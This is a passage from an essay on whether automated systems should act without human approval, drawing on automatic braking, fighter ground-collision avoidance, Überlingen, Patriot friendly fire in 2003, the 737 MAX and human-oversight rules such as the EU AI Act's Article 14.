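Cars raise the same question. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, considered a computer that detects hard braking by the car ahead and notices that its own driver isn't braking. It can sound a warning or apply the brakes. The probability that a warning prevents the accident is

P(detects the danger) × P(notices that the driver is not braking) × P(driver responds in time)

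Automatic braking removes the last factor. With made-up probabilities of 95%, 99% and 70%, a warning would prevent 66% of accidents and automatic braking would prevent 94%. But needless braking is worse than a needless warning, because the car behind may hit the braking car.

The computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence. But Inagaki and Sheridan note that if it only warns the driver, waiting leaves the driver less time to respond. A computer that acts for itself can wait without any drawback as long as it can still complete the action. The driver then has a chance to respond first, and if the driver does not, the computer acts on better evidence.

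In simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers accepted automatic braking well but were less willing to accept a system that prevented them from changing lanes into the path of a faster car, even though it prevented accidents better than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people are more willing to accept a machine that does what they have failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want. A possible compromise is to stiffen the steering wheel enough to discourage the lane change but still let the driver overpower it. Drivers might be less accepting of a real system, because the simulated one never made a mistake.

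### Fighter jets and the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US fighters applies this logic at high speed. It compares the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain, and if it predicts an imminent crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system does this at the last instant, and the pilot can override it.

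These conditions suit automatic action unusually well. A pilot who has fainted from the force of a turn will miss every alarm, so m is 1, and a pilot who is disoriented or fixated on a target may miss almost as many. The system waits until the last instant, which rules out most cases in which the pilot would have pulled up anyway. A needless pull-up usually means a few seconds of unwanted climbing, though in combat the consequences might be worse. Air Combat Command, the Air Force organisation responsible for its fighters, requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision.

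Lockheed Martin credits the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since it entered service in late 2014. One of the pilots was a student who lost consciousness during a fast manoeuvre and came round as the aircraft was recovering. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground had caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. Both organisations helped create the system, and a count of saves does not include needless activations. But a warning probably could not have saved the unconscious student. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the service is still expanding and upgrading it.

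Automatic action can also be much more limited than taking over the aircraft. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. Its pilots had applied full thrust immediately after a terrain warning, but they had left the speed brakes extended from their descent. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract the brakes would have prevented the crash, and that it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes at once. Such a mechanism would complete the pilot's decision rather than replace it, so it would rarely activate wrongly and would do little harm if it did.

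### The Überlingen collision

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which leaves the maneuver to the pilots. When another aircraft comes dangerously close, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend. Pilots should respond within five seconds. Inagaki notes that TCAS occasionally issues unnecessary advisories and that pilots may disregard one if they are certain it is wrong.

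On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Germany's aircraft accident investigation agency, the BFU, reported on the collision in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The times below combine the BFU timeline with intervals reported by the aviation journalist David Learmount.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
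|---|---|
| 43 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 13 | The 757's crew report that they are descending because of TCAS |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to increase its climb |

The 757's crew immediately obeyed their advisory to descend. The Tupolev's crew noticed their advisory to climb but obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. In the BFU transcript, one Tupolev crew member remarks, "It says 'climb'", and another says of the controller, "He is guiding us down". They did not tell the controller about the advisory.

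The crew had received two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one, so a slow reaction does not explain the missed action. If both aircraft had flown their advisories automatically, they would very probably have missed each other, because one would have climbed while the other descended. But a single accident can't show that automatic manoeuvres would be better overall. That also depends on how often pilots rightly reject an advisory, and on what happens when only one of two aircraft has the equipment.

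Clearer rules could achieve much of the same benefit. The investigators criticised ambiguous procedures for using TCAS, as well as shortcomings in Swiss air traffic control. In a passage FlightGlobal quotes, they wrote that TCAS is designed for only one response to an advisory, which is to follow it. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, similarly holds that advisories take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground.

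A crew that follows this rule will rarely miss a true advisory, but it will also follow nearly every unnecessary one. In the formula, f approaches 1 and the left side approaches zero. When pilots must almost always obey a system, automating it removes little human judgement.

### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and that eight of those engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. According to an Army Research Laboratory report, 18% of engagements were friendly-fire incidents, which matches two out of eleven.

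These figures come from airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Two of those sorties, or about one in 20,000, ended in mistaken shootings, but these made up nearly one in five engagements. The Defense Science Board found that operators had learned to trust a largely automatic system designed for heavy missile attacks. The board recommended more operator oversight and control.

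One of the aircraft was a British Tornado, shot down on 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query to check whether it was a friendly aircraft and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, and they fired. A ministerial statement in Hansard (2004) lists contributory causes that include the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment and the wide criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles.

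The nine successful or probably successful engagements were all against ballistic missiles, so they don't show how reliable the warnings of anti-radiation missiles were. Designers need a separate estimate of q for each kind of alarm. A system could reasonably fire automatically at ballistic missiles, which move very differently from aircraft, and still require the operator's approval to fire at a category of target that a returning jet might fit.

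The weapon's crew made the decision to launch at the Tornado, although the shooting is sometimes described as an error by an autonomous weapon. The crew had little independent evidence against the classification, and their only other check failed because of a fault in the Tornado. Requiring a person to approve each shot gives little protection if that person sees only the machine's conclusion and a second cue that can fail silently. The Defense Science Board also called for better identification equipment and sharing of radar tracks, and for safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. Those measures would make the alarms more reliable whether a person or the automation decides to fire.

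### The Boeing 737 MAX

An action that is harmless once may be deadly if a fault makes the machine repeat it. MCAS, software on Boeing's 737 MAX, moved part of the tail to push the nose down when the wings seemed to be meeting the air at too steep an angle. Its original version relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for that angle. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor in use gave false readings soon after take-off. The software pushed the nose down repeatedly, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

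MCAS depended completely on its sensors. After a sensor failure, every activation is false and the activations keep coming, even though q might seem high on average because the sensors seldom fail. The pilots' ability to reverse the movement was supposed to limit the harm from a false activation, and the Lion Air crew did reverse it more than 20 times. But the faulty sensor also set off other warnings, so the crew had to find the cause of the problem while fighting its effects.

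Boeing's redesign addressed each of these weaknesses. The software now compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree substantially, which makes the alarm more reliable. To limit the harm from a false activation, it acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it moves the tail only as far as pilots can counter with the control column.

Automation can also counteract the pilot when its sensors are working. Inagaki describes the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan. A pilot had accidentally commanded the autopilot to abandon the landing, then tried to continue descending without properly cancelling the command. The harder the pilot pushed the nose down, the more strongly the autopilot acted to raise it. A person must be able to stop an automatic action by doing what comes naturally in an emergency, without having to remember a procedure.

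### Rules that already draw the line

Nuclear standards use time to determine which actions must be automatic. Under the German 30-minute rule, a plant must be able to control the accidents it is designed for without any action by its operators in the first half hour. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets minimum times that designers must allow for operators to diagnose an event and carry out the response. Designers can count on the operators in a safety analysis only if the plant can wait that long; otherwise, the protection has to be automatic.

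In effect, these standards assume that m is too high in the first minutes of an accident. Designers then don't have to estimate m for every event, and it is harder for them to justify a cheaper design with optimistic assumptions about operators. A fixed time works for reactors because the automatic response, such as shutting down and cooling the core, is usually safe even when the alarm is false. It would be a bad rule for a weapon, because having less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire on an aircraft doesn't make the aircraft any more likely to be hostile.

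A time rule also doesn't settle how the operator and the machine should share the work. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki used computer simulations to study the response to a burst tube in a reactor's steam generator. Inagaki reports that a system that acted unless the operator vetoed it finished soonest on average, while one that acted first and then informed the operator produced the lowest workload. The rule can't prevent operators from undoing a correct automatic response either. At Three Mile Island, emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators cut it back because they thought the reactor had too much water.

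Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires designers to make sure that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. These requirements don't include approving every action, so a fast automatic response could comply if people can meaningfully supervise and stop the system.

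Article 14 does not yet apply. According to the National Law Review, an amendment published in July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by certain safety laws, such as medical devices, the European Union's amended text sets the date at 2 August 2028. The Act excludes military systems, so it would not cover the warship. Civil aviation mostly follows its own legislation, which is due to add corresponding requirements.

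### Control and responsibility in name only

A veto can meet a requirement for human control without giving the operator any real control. Suppose the warship's computer will fire in four seconds unless the officer objects, and the officer usually needs six seconds to judge an aircraft. If the officer stops only one false alarm in twenty, the other 95% still lead to a launch. The veto could even do harm if designers accept more false alarms because they expect the officer to catch them. Designers should measure how many false alarms operators stop within the time allowed, while they are also handling other work, and credit the veto with only those.

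In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, the engineer Amy Pritchett objects more broadly that people are poor monitors, yet designers expect them to notice subtle problems and take over instantly, often in situations they rarely practise. Most autonomous systems can't detect when they have reached their limits and alert the supervisor, who has to work out alone when to intervene. The evidence on complacency supports her. Leaving people an active part in the task, such as releasing the weapon, is a partial answer, but it helps only if they have time to act.

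Pritchett also says that the human supervisor cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. This is hard to accept when the supervisor had no chance to affect the outcome. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that if a person had too little time to decide and act, it may be unwise to blame them merely because they had formal authority. They point out that the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. If this means a human must always be in control, it rules out the automatic braking that could save a driver who has failed to react.

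The safety of the Tornado's crew and of passengers on other aircraft depended on decisions people had made well before any alarm. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US investigators concluded that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement. Other people had set the classification criteria, trained the crew to trust the software and deployed the system in crowded airspace. They had far more time than the crew did, and it seems fair to hold them responsible for those choices.

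Inagaki describes three modes for Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system. In manual mode, the operator controls everything. In "automatic special", the system prepares the weapon but a person has to press the fire button. In fully automatic mode, the system defends the ship without waiting for anyone, because the crew may not have time to respond. A commander can choose between these modes hours before an attack, using information about civil air routes and the weapons an enemy is likely to use. That choice can give the commander real control even when having four seconds to veto an action does not, provided that the commander knows how often the system is wrong in those conditions and changes the mode when the conditions change.
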